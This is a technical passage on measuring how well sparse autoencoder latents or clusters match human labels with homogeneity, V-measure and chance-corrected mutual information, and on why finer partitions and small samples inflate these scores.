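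The remedy is to score each latent on whether an input is in one given class or in any other. The perfect detector then scores 1, and the latent that is active on 500 classes scores 0.09 for any one of them. The evaluator still has to pick a class for each latent. Jacquier and colleagues pick the class with the most images that activate the latent, and call it the dominant class. This choice depends on the labels, so it should also be made on separate inputs.

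Unlike homogeneity, their purity measure is calculated only from the images on which the latent is active, so a latent active on a single image has a purity of 1. In a set of 50,000 images with 50 per class, the homogeneity of such a latent for its class would be about 0.02, because it is inactive on the other 49 images in that class.

### The most active latent

Testing whether the whole code determines which of the 1,000 classes an image belongs to requires units derived from the whole code. One way is to assign each image to the latent with the highest value, which partitions the images. Homogeneity can then reach a perfect score of 1 if each class has its own latent that is always the most active on images of that class.

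Keeping only the latent with the highest value discards the information in the others. Suppose an SAE has latents for "red", "blue", "car" and "bus", and the dataset contains pictures of red cars, blue cars, red buses and blue buses in equal numbers. Two latents are active on each picture, one for its color and one for its vehicle type. If the color latents always have the higher values, the units are "red" and "blue". Homogeneity is then 1 for color and 0 for vehicle type, although the latents encode both.

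Which latent comes first may also depend on an arbitrary scale. In a ReLU SAE, doubling a latent's encoder weights and bias and halving its decoder weights leaves the reconstruction unchanged. Doing this enough times to "car" and "bus" would reverse the two scores above. Jacquier and colleagues remove this arbitrary scale by fixing the length of every latent's decoder vector at 1, as is usual. For an SAE without that constraint, the evaluator can remove it by multiplying each latent's value by the length of its decoder vector before comparing latents.

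Dividing each latent's value by its average over the inputs where it is active makes it less likely that a single latent has the highest value on every input. This division also changes the partition, so it has to be reported with the score.

### The whole pattern of active latents

An evaluator who wants to keep all of the code might use the complete set of active latents as the unit, so that two inputs share a unit only if exactly the same latents are active on both. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) call this set the signature in *Beyond a Bag of Features*. Zhang and colleagues warn that a full pattern can group too few inputs together, because it specifies the state of every latent.

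Two inputs rarely activate exactly the same latents, because there are about 10¹⁸⁰ ways of choosing 64 active latents out of 16,384. *Neural networks behave as hash encoders* (He, Lei and colleagues, 2021) counts the patterns in older networks trained to classify small images. These networks are not SAEs, but their neurons also switch on and off. If *n* images produce *m* different patterns, the "redundancy ratio" is (*n* − *m*)/*n*. It was close to zero for nearly all of the trained networks, meaning that almost every image had its own pattern.

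A unit with one input is always pure, so homogeneity is 1 if every input has its own pattern. It stays close to 1 if a few inputs share patterns. Suppose 10,000 inputs have 9,900 patterns because 100 pairs of inputs share a pattern, and the two inputs in each pair have different labels. Only 200 inputs are then in mixed units, and H(C|K) is 0.02 bits. With two equally common labels, homogeneity is 0.98.

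This calculation does not depend on what the SAE has learned. If someone shuffled the labels at random, the score would still be at least 0.98. An untrained SAE with equally varied patterns would score as well as a trained one. The plug-in score for full patterns is therefore uninformative unless many inputs share each pattern.

Similar patterns can still be informative when identical ones are too rare. He et al. found that images of the same category had patterns close to one another, and that simple clustering of the patterns separated the categories fairly well in the wider networks. Bolik et al. measure the similarity of two signatures as the number of latents they share divided by the number that appear in either. They use this similarity to group words into as many clusters as there are human categories, then compare the clusters with the categories using chance-corrected mutual information.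 Homogeneity can also be used to score such clusters. But the score then depends on both the SAE and the clustering method, and either may be the cause of a poor result.

Bolik and colleagues also put adjectives in front of nouns and found that some of the latents originally active on the noun dropped out. A yellow shovel is still a shovel, so one would expect the latents for "shovel" to remain active and those for "yellow" to be added. Inputs that people see as sharing a concept may thus share fewer latents than expected.

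A compromise is to group inputs by which of a few chosen latents are active. Klotz and colleagues build coalitions of latents and count a concept as present if any latent in the coalition is active. Zhang and colleagues require all latents in a group to be active. In one of Zhang and colleagues' artificial examples, where other concepts surrounded the target on all sides, the F1 score rose from 0.41 with one latent to 0.89 with seven. Both rules give just two units, one for inputs where the concept counts as present and one for the rest. Keeping every combination of *m* latents separate gives up to 2^*m* units, which is 1,024 for ten latents and over a million for twenty, and brings back the problem of nearly empty units.

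### A predictor in place of units

The last option is to train a small model that predicts a probability for each label from the code. Let K be the exact code, including the values, so that each distinct code is its own unit. A contingency table can't estimate H(C|K) for units this fine, but the model's predictions can bound it.

Let *p(c|k)* be the true probability of label *c* given code *k*, and let *q(c|k)* be the predictor's probability. The predictor's cross-entropy is its average surprise at the true label:

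$$L = \mathbb{E}\big[-\log_2 q(C|K)\big]$$

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, split this into two parts by multiplying and dividing by the true probability inside the logarithm:

$$L = \mathbb{E}\big[-\log_2 p(C|K)\big] + \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 \frac{p(C|K)}{q(C|K)}\right] = H(C|K) + \text{estimation error}$$

The first part is the conditional entropy. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true and predicted probabilities, averaged over codes, and it can't be negative. To see this, use the fact that ln *x* never exceeds *x* − 1. For any code *k*,

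$$\sum_c p(c|k)\,\ln\frac{q(c|k)}{p(c|k)} \;\le\; \sum_c p(c|k)\left(\frac{q(c|k)}{p(c|k)} - 1\right) \;\le\; 1 - 1 = 0$$

and the divergence is the left-hand side with its sign reversed (and converted to bits). So the expected cross-entropy is at least H(C|K), and

$$1 - \frac{L}{H(C)} \;\le\; 1 - \frac{H(C|K)}{H(C)}$$

The left side, the predictor-based homogeneity, is a lower bound on true homogeneity. The two are equal only if the predictor's probabilities are exactly right.

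The 10,000 inputs from the start of this section show how the bound behaves. Suppose the predictor only learns whether the latent is active. If it gives the concept a probability of 0.5 when the latent is active and 50/9,900 when it is not, L is 0.0553 bits and the score is 0.32, the same as from the table. Now suppose it is overconfident and gives a higher probability whenever the latent is active:

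| Probability of the concept when the latent is active | Score |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.32 |
| 0.9 | 0.22 |
| 0.99 | 0.03 |
| 0.999 | −0.18 |

Table-based homogeneity is never negative, but this score can be. A negative value means that the predictor did worse than always predicting the overall label frequencies without using the code. This usually happens on new data. A predictor with thousands of latents can find accidental patterns in its training examples and make confident predictions from them, and each confident mistake lowers the score sharply. The latent in the table is the same in every row, so a negative score does not show that the code lacks the information.

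On its own training examples, the predictor can instead memorize the labels and push its cross-entropy below the true H(C|K), so the bound is valid only for inputs not used in training. *Usable Information and Evolution of Optimal Representations During Training* (2020) therefore uses the cross-entropy on the test set. Even there, the bound holds only in expectation, and a small test set can give a score that is too high by chance.

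Beattie and colleagues use this method for single latents. For each pair of latent and class, they fit a logistic curve that predicts the probability of the class from the latent's value, and then select the best latent for each class. This requires almost 2.5 million curves for 16,384 latents and 151 classes. Their score, "probe R", is 1 − L/L_π, where L is the curve's cross-entropy and L_π is the cross-entropy of a model that doesn't use the latent. If that model uses the correct frequency of the class, L_π equals H(C), so probe R is the predictor-based homogeneity of one latent for one concept. The score uses the latent's actual value, so it needs no threshold. But a logistic curve can only rise or only fall, so it can't represent a concept that occurs only at middle values of the latent.

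### How strong the predictor should be

Pimentel and colleagues argue for using the best predictor available, because a better one brings the bound closer to the true value. *Understanding Probe Behaviors through Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* (2023) supports this premise with the case of linear predictors, which have limited capacity and underestimate the true mutual information.

The argument is sound if the aim is to estimate H(C|K). However, Pimentel and colleagues also show that if every sentence gets its own representation, the representation contains exactly as much information about the label as the sentence does, because a sufficiently powerful predictor could recover the sentence from it. The same reasoning applies to any SAE code from which the input can be recovered. A perfect predictor would give all such SAEs the same score, which would describe the inputs rather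 than the SAEs.

For learned features, it is usually more useful to measure how much a person or a simple rule could read from the code. Beattie and colleagues restrict their predictor to one latent because people can't browse features that make sense only in combination. A linear predictor on the whole code can recover more, and a deep network more still. The type of predictor is therefore part of the score's definition, and evaluators should use the same type for every SAE they compare.

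Comparing scores still requires care because each is a lower bound. If one SAE scores 0.6 and another 0.5, the second code may contain more information in a form that the predictor can't use. Pimentel and colleagues run into this problem when they subtract one estimate from another. The true difference can't be negative, but the estimated difference can be, because each estimate has its own error.

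### Inputs with several labels

A photograph may show a dog, a ball and a tree. A crude way to handle several labels is to enter the photograph three times, once with each label. Even perfect features then can't score 1, because a unit of identical photographs contains the three labels in equal shares and has an entropy of 1.58 bits.

Treating each combination of labels as one class avoids this but creates too many classes. The bird dataset that Klotz and colleagues use has 312 attributes, so nearly every bird could have its own combination. It is usually better to score each concept separately as present or absent and to report the scores individually or as an average. But the average counts overlapping concepts more than once. If knives and forks always appear together, features that reveal one also reveal the other and get credit twice.

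An evaluator who wants a single figure without double counting can take the labels in order:

$$H(C_1, C_2|K) = H(C_1|K) + H(C_2|K, C_1)$$

*Formalizing the Binding Problem* (2026) estimates the joint conditional entropy of the labels with one predictor per label. Each predictor receives the representation and the earlier labels, and the estimate is the sum of their cross-entropies. If the fork label always matches an earlier knife label, it adds nothing to the sum. To get a homogeneity score, the evaluator divides the sum by the joint entropy of the labels and subtracts the result from one. When there are many labels, their joint entropy also has to be estimated. Overestimating it raises the score, which is then no longer guaranteed to be a lower bound on the true homogeneity.

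### Inputs on which no latent is active

An input with an empty code has no most active latent. Many programs assign it to one anyway, because functions that find the largest entry commonly return the first when all entries are equal. All such inputs are then placed in the first latent's unit.

Suppose a dataset has 500 photographs of dogs and 500 of cats. Of these, 900 are in units that contain only one species, and the other 100, half of each species, have no active latent. Homogeneity is 0.90 if those 100 photographs form their own unit. It is 0.84 if the program adds them to the unit for the first latent, which already has 100 dogs, and 1 if the evaluator leaves them out.

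Giving inputs with an empty code their own unit is the most honest choice, because an observer can also see that a code is empty. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) clusters examples by their SAE activity but excludes the 5% with the least activity (12,993 examples) as a "silent bucket". This makes sense there because the method compares the directions of codes, which are unstable when the codes are nearly empty. A homogeneity score that leaves out such inputs should be reported with the share left out.

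### Tokens, patches or whole documents

An SAE for a language model produces a code for every token, but the label may belong to a whole document. Suppose half of a set of 100-token documents are about chess, and a latent is active on exactly one token in each of these and nowhere else. If every token inherits its document's label, the latent's homogeneity is only 0.005, because the latent is inactive on the other 99 tokens of each chess document, just as it is on every token of the other documents. If each document is instead treated as one unit, and the latent counts as active when it is active on any token in the document, homogeneity is 1.

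The score should therefore be computed at the level of the label, which means combining the codes within each labeled input. For images of butterflies, Beattie and colleagues take each latent's highest value over all patches. Bolik and colleagues, whose labels apply to words, include every latent that is active on any token of the word. Under both rules, a latent is more likely to count as active on a longer input. A latent that is active at random on one token in 1,000 will be active somewhere in about 10% of 100-token documents but in 63% of 1,000-token documents. If articles are long and reviews are short, this meaningless latent helps to distinguish articles from reviews. Cutting all documents to the same length prevents this.

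When small parts of an input have their own labels, each part can be scored as a unit. Beattie and colleagues divide each image into 256 patches and compare the latents with the class of object in each patch. This gives larger objects more weight, so a sky that covers 100 patches counts 100 times as much as a lamp that covers one. Neighboring patches are also very similar, so the predictor's training and test sets should not contain patches from the same image.

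The following table lists the options by the question that an evaluator wants to answer.

| Question | Unit | Target | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does this latent detect this concept? | The latent, active or inactive | Concept present or absent | Homogeneity, with precision and recall |
| How well does this latent single out one of many classes? | The latent, active or inactive | Its dominant class or any other, chosen on separate inputs | Homogeneity |
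| Does the strongest latent reveal the class? | The most active latent, plus one unit for silent inputs | All classes | Homogeneity, with the number of units |
| Do inputs with similar codes belong to the same class? | A cluster of codes | All classes | Homogeneity, with the clustering method |
| Does the exact set of active latents reveal the class? | The full pattern | All classes | None from a table if patterns rarely repeat; use a predictor |
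| How much can a simple rule read from one latent or the whole code? | None; a predictor receives the values | One concept or all classes | 1 − L/H(C) on new inputs, with the type of predictor |
| How much does the code reveal about several labels at once? | None; one predictor per label, given the earlier labels | All labels jointly | 1 − summed cross-entropy / joint entropy of the labels |

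## Why finer partitions score higher

Homogeneity is 1 if every input has a unit to itself, as the full patterns of latents showed. More generally, splitting units can raise homogeneity but never lower it.

### What a split does to the score

Take one unit *k* and split it into parts. Let $w_i$ be the share of the unit's inputs that go to part *i*, let $p(c|k)$ be the share of label *c* in the whole unit, and let $p(c|k_i)$ be its share in part *i*. The other units stay as they were, so H(C|K) falls by

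$$\Delta = p(k)\Big[H(C|K{=}k) - \sum_i w_i\,H(C|K{=}k_i)\Big]$$

The label shares of the whole unit are the weighted average of the shares in its parts, $p(c|k) = \sum_i w_i\,p(c|k_i)$. Writing out the entropies and using this average gives

$$\Delta = p(k)\sum_i w_i \sum_c p(c|k_i)\,\log_2\frac{p(c|k_i)}{p(c|k)}$$

The inner sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the distribution of labels in one part and the distribution in the whole unit. The previous section showed that this divergence is never negative, so Δ is never negative, and homogeneity rises by Δ/H(C). Splitting one unit after another can produce any refinement, so the result holds for all refinements.

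Information theorists state the same result as "conditioning cannot raise entropy". Someone who knows which part an input is in also knows the unit, and extra knowledge can't increase uncertainty on average.

The divergence is zero only if the two sets of shares are identical, so a split leaves homogeneity unchanged exactly when every part has the same mix of labels as the original unit. Splitting a pure unit always meets this condition. For example, if the labels are species, dividing a unit that contains only dogs into beagles and poodles doesn't change homogeneity.

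### Real gains and accidental gains

In the 80-image example, unit 1 holds 30 cats and 10 dogs, and unit 2 holds 10 cats and 30 dogs. The table shows three ways to split unit 1, and the extreme case where every image has its own unit.

| Partition | What unit 1 becomes | Homogeneity | Completeness | V-measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 30 cats and 10 dogs | 0.189 | 0.189 | 0.189 |
| Clean split | 30 cats; 10 dogs | 0.594 | 0.423 | 0.494 |
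| Two equal copies | 15 cats and 5 dogs, twice | 0.189 | 0.126 | 0.151 |
| Random split | 18 cats and 3 dogs; 12 cats and 7 dogs | 0.214 | 0.142 | 0.171 |
| One unit per image | 40 single images (and 40 more from unit 2) | 1 | 0.158 | 0.273 |

The clean split adds information about the animal. Unit 1 accounted for half of the remaining 0.811 bits, and separating its cats from its dogs removes that half. The two equal copies add no information about the animal, so their homogeneity stays at 0.189. Their completeness falls because H(K) grows from 1 bit to 1.5 while the mutual information stays the same.

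Suppose the random split assigns each image in unit 1 to one of two parts by a coin toss. The toss is independent of the animal, so with unlimited images both parts would be three-quarters cats and the gain would be zero. With only 40 images, the two parts rarely have such equal proportions. Here one part has 18 cats and 3 dogs and the other has 12 cats and 7 dogs, which lowers H(C|K) from 0.811 bits to 0.786.

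This was a fairly lucky draw. Over many repetitions, such a coin-toss split raises homogeneity by about 0.01 on average. The proof above uses only the shares in a table, so it applies to the counts in a sample as much as to the true probabilities. Each meaningless split therefore raises the sample score or leaves it unchanged. These errors can't cancel out as random errors often do, and further splits add to the total.

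Scoring predictions on new images distinguishes the two kinds of gain. The label shares in each part serve as predicted probabilities, and the score is the predictor-based homogeneity of the previous section. If the clean split sorts new images equally well, the score is again 0.594. After the coin-toss split, the predicted share of cats is 86% in one part and 63% in the other, but new images are 75% cats in both. The score is 0.163, lower than the 0.189 without the split.

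A larger sample also reduces the accidental gain. With 8,000 images instead of 80, a coin-toss split of unit 1 adds only about 0.0001 on average, while the clean split still adds 0.406. In practice, many splits produce both accidental and real gain.

### Why V-measure does not cure the problem

V-measure includes completeness, which falls when units are added unnecessarily. In the table, V-measure drops for the equal copies and for the random split, as it should. But giving every image its own unit raises V-measure from 0.189 to 0.273.

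This extreme case scores higher than the two original units because its completeness stays above zero. Identifying one image among 80 takes log₂ 80, or 6.32 bits. Knowing that the image shows a cat narrows the candidates from 80 to 40, which saves 1 bit, so completeness is 1/6.32 = 0.158. Homogeneity is 1, and the score is the harmonic mean of the two.

The formula V = 2I/(H(C) + H(K)) shows when a split pays off. Suppose that it adds ΔI bits to the mutual information and ΔH bits to H(K). V-measure then rises exactly when

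$$\frac{\Delta I}{\Delta H} > \frac{V}{2}$$

For the original 80-image partition, V-measure rises only if the ratio of added information to added unit entropy exceeds 0.094. The random split adds 0.025 bits of information and 0.5 bits of unit entropy, a ratio of 0.05, so V-measure falls. Giving each image its own unit adds 0.811 bits of information and 5.32 bits of unit entropy, a ratio of 0.15, so V-measure rises. The threshold is lowest when V-measure is low, so V-measure offers the least protection against needless splitting on hard tasks, where every method does badly.

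Reichart and Rappoport constructed a clear example of this failure, using two clusterings of 100 items from ten classes of ten. In the first, each of ten clusters contains seven items from one class and one item from each of three other classes. The second puts each item in its own cluster. All 30 university graduates they asked preferred the first, but V-measure scores it at about 0.59 and the single-item clusters at 0.667.

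This also happens in large samples. With one unit per input, V-measure is 2H(C)/(H(C) + log₂ *N*), which is two-thirds whenever H(C) is half of log₂ *N*. For example, 10,000 images in 100 equal classes would also score two-thirds.

Reichart and Rappoport also tested V-measure on an algorithm that creates grammatical labels for the phrases of a sentence. On English newspaper text, its first stage produced 2,916 labels, 2,282 of which applied to only one phrase each. A later stage merged them into either 26 labels or 8. V-measure was similar for all three results, at 0.40 for 2,916 labels, 0.44 for 26 and 0.41 for 8. The sum H(C|K) + H(K|C), where lower is better, fell from 3.83 to 2.32 and then 1.90. Reichart and Rappoport attribute the similar V-measure scores to the H(K) in the divisor of completeness, because H(K) grows with the number of labels even if many of them are useless.

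### More clusters of speech sounds

Speech researchers face this problem when they choose how many clusters to use. The measures they commonly report come from *HuBERT* (Hsu, Bolte and colleagues, 2021). HuBERT is a speech model trained to predict which clusters the masked frames of a recording belong to. The paper judges the clusters by comparing them with phone labels on three measures: phone purity, cluster purity and PNMI, which is speech researchers' name for homogeneity.

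Phone purity and cluster purity are easy to confuse. Phone purity is ordinary purity with phones as the labels. Cluster purity swaps the roles of phones and clusters. It is the share of a phone's frames that fall in its most common cluster, averaged over phones with weights given by their frequency. It usually decreases as the number of clusters grows.

Hsu and colleagues warn that phone purity is less meaningful for comparing different numbers of units, because it would be 100% if each frame had its own unit. PNMI would also be 1 in that case, though they don't repeat the warning for it. In their results, going from 100 to 500 clusters raised PNMI from 0.253 to 0.287 for simple acoustic measurements, and from 0.575 to 0.686 for the internal features of a HuBERT model. The number of clusters can't explain the gap between the two kinds of feature, because the gap is there even when both have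 the same number of clusters.

They also trained new models to predict clusters of the simple acoustic measurements. PNMI was 0.227 with 50 clusters, 0.243 with 100 and 0.276 with 500. The resulting speech recognisers had word error rates of 18.7%, 17.9% and 18.4%, so the last increase in PNMI brought no improvement. The differences in error rate are small and may be partly noise, but they give no reason to choose 500 clusters over 100 because of the higher PNMI.

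Kothari, Gangwar and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Multi-Speaker Unit Vocoders*, tried much larger numbers of clusters. They clustered the features of a speech model trained on Indian languages, and then trained vocoders, which are networks that turn a sequence of cluster numbers back into audible speech. A speech recogniser transcribed the output, and they counted the errors. The results for Hindi were as follows, with the vocoder receiving nothing but cluster numbers:

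| Clusters | 500 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNMI | 0.19 | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.44 | 0.50 |
| Phone purity | 0.291 | 0.338 | 0.398 | 0.477 | 0.522 |
| Cluster purity | 0.126 | 0.088 | 0.070 | 0.053 | 0.045 |
| Word error rate | 69.5% | 53.0% | 39.5% | 29.5% | 25.3% |

PNMI more than doubled, while cluster purity fell to about a third of its starting value. Bengali, Tamil and Telugu showed the same pattern.

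The falling error rate suggests that much of the rise in PNMI is real, because accidental matches between clusters and phone labels would not make speech easier to understand, and the vocoder was not trained on the test speakers. However, the error rate can't show how much of the rise is real, because finer clusters may also help the vocoder in ways unrelated to phones. Accidental gains are most likely with the largest numbers of clusters. An hour of speech contains 180,000 frames of 20 milliseconds, so 10,000 clusters would have only 18 frames each on average, spread over dozens of possible phones.

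Some of the extra clusters separated languages instead of phones. Kothari and colleagues found that the most frequent cluster for the vowel "aa" was the same in all four languages with 500 clusters, but different in each language with 10,000. If a cluster already contains only this vowel, dividing it by language leaves homogeneity unchanged and lowers completeness, as with the two equal copies of unit 1.

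### More clusters of word senses

In word sense induction, a program groups the occurrences of an ambiguous word by meaning without a dictionary, for example separating "mouse" the animal from "mouse" the computer device. Manandhar, Klapaftis and colleagues (2010) organised a competition, *SemEval-2010 Task 14*, in which 26 systems did this for 100 words with 8,915 test occurrences. Annotators found an average of 3.79 senses per word.

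Manandhar and Klapaftis proposed V-measure to replace the F-score used in an earlier competition, because the F-score suffers from the problem of matching. V-measure solved that problem but favoured systems with many clusters. The three best systems scored 0.162, 0.157 and 0.157, and produced between 10.8 and 17.5 clusters per word, about three to five times the number of senses.

Pedersen (2010), in *Duluth-WSI*, had entered some systems that assigned occurrences to clusters at random. The one with ten clusters came sixth. After the competition, he tried larger numbers:

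| Random clusters per word | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 33 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-measure | 0.023 | 0.036 | 0.044 | 0.053 | 0.086 | 0.139 | 0.187 | 0.232 |

With 33 or 50 clusters, random assignment scored higher than the winning system. Random clusters carry no information about meaning, so their entire score in this table is accidental. A word had 89 test occurrences on average, so 50 clusters contain fewer than two occurrences each on average, and a cluster with a single occurrence is always pure.

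The organisers then gave every occurrence its own cluster. Pedersen reports that this scored 0.317, almost twice the winning score. Klapaftis and Manandhar (2013) explain in *Evaluating Word Sense Induction and Disambiguation Methods* that the completeness of this solution is above zero because each cluster still captures a small part of a sense. Its homogeneity is 1, so a completeness of 0.19 is enough to produce a V-measure of about 0.317. Klapaftis and Manandhar also divided the words into three groups by how unevenly their senses were distributed, and no system beat the one-occurrence clusters in any group.

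Manandhar and colleagues note that V-measure did not rise steadily with the number of clusters. The system with 17.5 clusters per word scored slightly below the one with 10.8. It is more informative to compare each system with a random clustering of about the same size. The winner scored 0.162 with 10.8 clusters, while ten random clusters scored 0.086. Pedersen's best system scored 0.090 with 4.15 clusters, while four random clusters scored 0.044. Both systems roughly doubled the chance score, so both had learned something about the senses. The official ranking put the winner well ahead, largely because it used more clusters.

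To counter the bias, the organisers also reported a paired F-score, which measures whether pairs of occurrences that share a cluster also share a sense. It penalised the random systems heavily, but it had the opposite bias, favouring coarser partitions. Putting all occurrences of a word into one cluster scored 0.635, which no competing system beat.

Some newer systems score higher than the trivial solution of giving each occurrence its own cluster, but others still score lower. *In the LLM era, Word Sense Induction remains unsolved* (Mosolova, Candito and Ramisch, 2026) compares them on the same test, where the trivial solution gets a V-measure of 0.317 without any knowledge of the language. PolyLM, a language model that learns several senses for each word, reached 0.436 and GPT-4o reached 0.363, but two Llama models scored 0.165 and 0.294. On the paper's version of normalised mutual information,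 one cluster per occurrence scored 0.195, while no system scored above 0.081.

### Wider sparse autoencoders

When an evaluator assigns each input to its most active latent, there can be at most as many units as latents. A wider SAE can therefore sort inputs more finely, for example through feature splitting. Suppose a narrow SAE has one latent for both dogs and wolves, while a wider one has a latent for each. If the label is the species, the split is a real gain. If the wider SAE instead splits a latent for dogs into latents for beagles and poodles, homogeneity stays the same for the label "dog" but rises for labels that name the breed.

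Accidental gains grow with width too. Take 10,000 photographs, half of cats and half of dogs, and suppose that the latents have nothing to do with animals, so that each photograph lands in a random unit. The expected homogeneity then depends on the number of available units:

| Available units | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 65,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected homogeneity | 0.007 | 0.08 | 0.63 | 0.93 |

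These figures are for units that are all equally likely. In a real SAE, some latents are the most active on far more inputs than others, and many are never the most active, so the accidental part is usually smaller. Still, on a few thousand labeled inputs, an SAE with 65,000 latents should score higher than one with 1,000, even if it has learned nothing more about the concept.

Feature splitting can lower homogeneity when the evaluator scores single latents, because each latent gives only two units, active and inactive, however wide the SAE is. Suppose that one input in 100 shows a dog and that a narrow SAE has a latent active on exactly those inputs, with a homogeneity of 1. A wider SAE divides the dogs equally between two latents. Each now has full precision and 50% recall, like the detector in the previous section, so its homogeneity is only 0.44. If inputs are instead grouped by their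 most active latent, homogeneity stays at 1, because that latent still determines whether the input shows a dog. A report on feature splitting therefore has to state which of the two scores it used.

### Two separately trained SAEs

The proof applies only to refinements, and a wide SAE is not a refinement of a narrow one. It is trained from scratch, and its latents can take inputs from several of the narrow SAE's units. Suppose a narrow SAE sorts 40 photographs of wolves and 40 of bears perfectly into two units. A wider SAE has latents for wolves, bears and snow, and the snow latent is the most active one on ten photographs of each animal. A quarter of the photographs are now in an evenly mixed unit, so H(C|K) is 0.25 bits. Homogeneity has fallen from 1 to 0.75, even though there are more units.

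Paulo and Belrose found that even SAEs of the same width, trained on the same data, share only some of their features. So when SAEs are trained separately, homogeneity tends to rise with width but is not guaranteed to. The same is true of k-means with different numbers of clusters. In the speech results above, which come from separate clusterings, PNMI rose at every step, although this was not guaranteed.

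Partitions with more units tend to score higher for two reasons. First, more units allow more distinctions, some of which are likely to matter for the concept. Second, every partition refines the single-unit partition, whose homogeneity is 0, so chance raises each score above zero, and raises it more when there are more units. This happens even if neither SAE refines the other.

Within a single SAE, one partition can be a true refinement of another. If the units are patterns of chosen latents, adding an eleventh latent to a set of ten can only split the existing patterns, so homogeneity cannot fall. A small rise is no evidence that the eleventh latent is related to the concept.

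An evaluator can also combine two SAEs into a finer partition by recording both unit numbers for each input. The pair's homogeneity is always at least as high as that of either SAE alone. If the pair scores well above the wider SAE, the narrower one may contain information about the concept that the wider one lacks. But pairing also creates many more units, so part of the difference may be due to chance.

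### When finer units are no fault

Some of the rise in homogeneity is desirable. If the evaluator only wants to know whether the features determine the concept, separate latents for beagles and poodles work as well as a single latent for dogs. Lowering the score because the SAE also distinguishes breeds would penalise it for capturing information that the annotators did not record.

Reichart and Rappoport consider a similar argument about grammar, that the true number of labels is large because every verb has its own patterns, and that annotators chose a small number arbitrarily. They reply that most linguistic theories agree on a level of description with at most dozens of labels, such as noun phrase and verb phrase. This is a good reply if the goal is for an algorithm to rediscover those categories. It is weaker for learned features, because nobody has established how finely a network should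 divide its inputs, and the evaluator may only want to know what an observer can infer from the features.

The argument for finer units holds only if the units recur. A column of serial numbers in a database determines every other column because no two rows share a number, but the existing rows can't be used to predict a new row's other values from its serial number. Likewise, a partition with one unit per image determines the species in all 80 images but has no unit for an 81st. A beagle latent can be active on photographs that nobody has labeled yet, where its link with the label "dog" may or may not hold.

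Finer units also require more labeled examples, because an observer can infer a label from a unit only after seeing labeled examples from it. With 26 units this takes a few dozen examples, but with 10,000 it takes at least 10,000, and many more if some units are rare. Two SAEs can therefore determine a concept equally well even though one requires hundreds of times more labels before anyone can use it.

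## Correcting for the number of units and the size of the sample

The real gains from finer units and the accidental gains from small samples need different corrections, and an evaluator who applies the wrong one may wrongly think the problem is solved.

### How large the accidental part is

A plug-in entropy, which is computed from observed frequencies, is too low on average. *Improved Estimation of Entropy for Evaluation of Word Sense Induction* (Li, Titov and Sporleder, 2014) shows that the average shortfall equals the expected Kullback–Leibler divergence between the observed frequencies and the true ones. For a variable with *m* possible values and a large sample of size *N*, the shortfall is about (*m* − 1)/(2*N* ln 2) bits.

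Mutual information is H(C) + H(K) − H(C,K). The pair (C,K) has the most possible values, so its entropy has the largest shortfall, and because it enters with a minus sign, it pushes the result up. With |C| labels and |K| units, the average error is

$$\frac{(|C||K|-1)-(|C|-1)-(|K|-1)}{2N\ln 2} = \frac{(|C|-1)(|K|-1)}{2N\ln 2}\ \text{bits}$$

If the units have nothing to do with the concept, the true mutual information is zero and this error is the whole score.

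Suppose the same 80 images, 40 of cats and 40 of dogs, are put at random into 20 units of four. The formula gives 19/(160 × 0.693), or 0.17 bits, but the exact figure is higher. If a coin toss decided each label, a unit of four would be pure with probability 1/8, split three to one with probability 1/2 and split evenly with probability 3/8. Its average entropy would be 0.5 × 0.811 + 0.375 × 1 = 0.781 bits, which is 0.22 below the label's true entropy of 1 bit. If the collection must contain exactly 40 of each, the difference is 0.21. In both cases, the random units score higher on average than the two real units, whose homogeneity is 0.189.

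The formula works only when most cells of the table would hold several inputs. For 10,000 photographs of cats and dogs, it gives 0.007 bits with 100 random units and 0.07 with 1,000, close to the exact values of 0.007 and 0.08. With 65,000 available units, it gives 4.7 bits, which is impossible for a label with an entropy of 1 bit. When this condition holds, an evaluator with two labels needs about 72 labeled inputs per unit to keep the accidental part below 0.01 bits.

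Rare concepts are affected more, because homogeneity divides the error by H(C), which is small for them. If 100 of 10,000 inputs contain the concept and the inputs fall at random into 1,000 units of ten, the expected homogeneity is 0.43. The same units would score about 0.08 for a concept present in half of the inputs, so a single baseline can't be used for a whole list of concepts.

### Shuffling the labels

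The simplest way to estimate how much of the homogeneity score is due to chance is to shuffle the labels among the inputs, keep the unit assignments fixed, and recompute the score, repeating this a few hundred times. Shuffling destroys any relation between label and unit but preserves the size of every unit and the frequency of every label. The average score over the shuffles is the baseline. The share of shuffles that score at least as high as the real labels estimates how often chance alone would produce a score that high.

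Vinh, Epps and Bailey (2009), in *Information Theoretic Measures for Clusterings Comparison*, demonstrated the need for such a baseline by comparing random clusterings with a fixed "true" one. They generated 10,000 random clusterings for each number of clusters, and the average normalised mutual information rose steadily with that number, most visibly when there were few data points per cluster. They also derived the exact average over all shuffles, which makes the simulation unnecessary:

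$$E[I] = \sum_c\sum_k\sum_n \frac{n}{N}\,\log_2\!\frac{N\,n}{a_c\,a_k}\;P(n), \qquad P(n)=\frac{\binom{a_k}{n}\binom{N-a_k}{a_c-n}}{\binom{N}{a_c}}$$

Here $a_c$ is the number of inputs with label *c*, $a_k$ is the size of unit *k*, and *P(n)* is the probability that a shuffle puts exactly *n* inputs with label *c* into unit *k*. The innermost sum runs over the possible values of *n*, starting from 1.

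To correct a score, subtract the baseline from it and from its maximum. For homogeneity this gives

$$\text{adjusted homogeneity} = \frac{I - E[I]}{H(C) - E[I]}$$

An evaluator who has only the shuffled average *b* can compute adjusted homogeneity as (*h* − *b*)/(1 − *b*), where *h* is the observed homogeneity. For the two-unit partition, E[I] is 0.009 bits, so adjusted homogeneity is (0.189 − 0.009)/(1 − 0.009), or about 0.18. The average adjusted homogeneity for the 20 random units is zero.

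With one unit per image, every shuffle also produces pure units, so E[I] equals H(C) and the formula gives 0/0. Adjusted mutual information, the version Vinh and colleagues propose, avoids this by replacing H(C) in the divisor with a combination of H(C) and H(K), such as their mean. With one unit per image, that mean is 3.66 bits and the numerator is still zero, so the score is zero.

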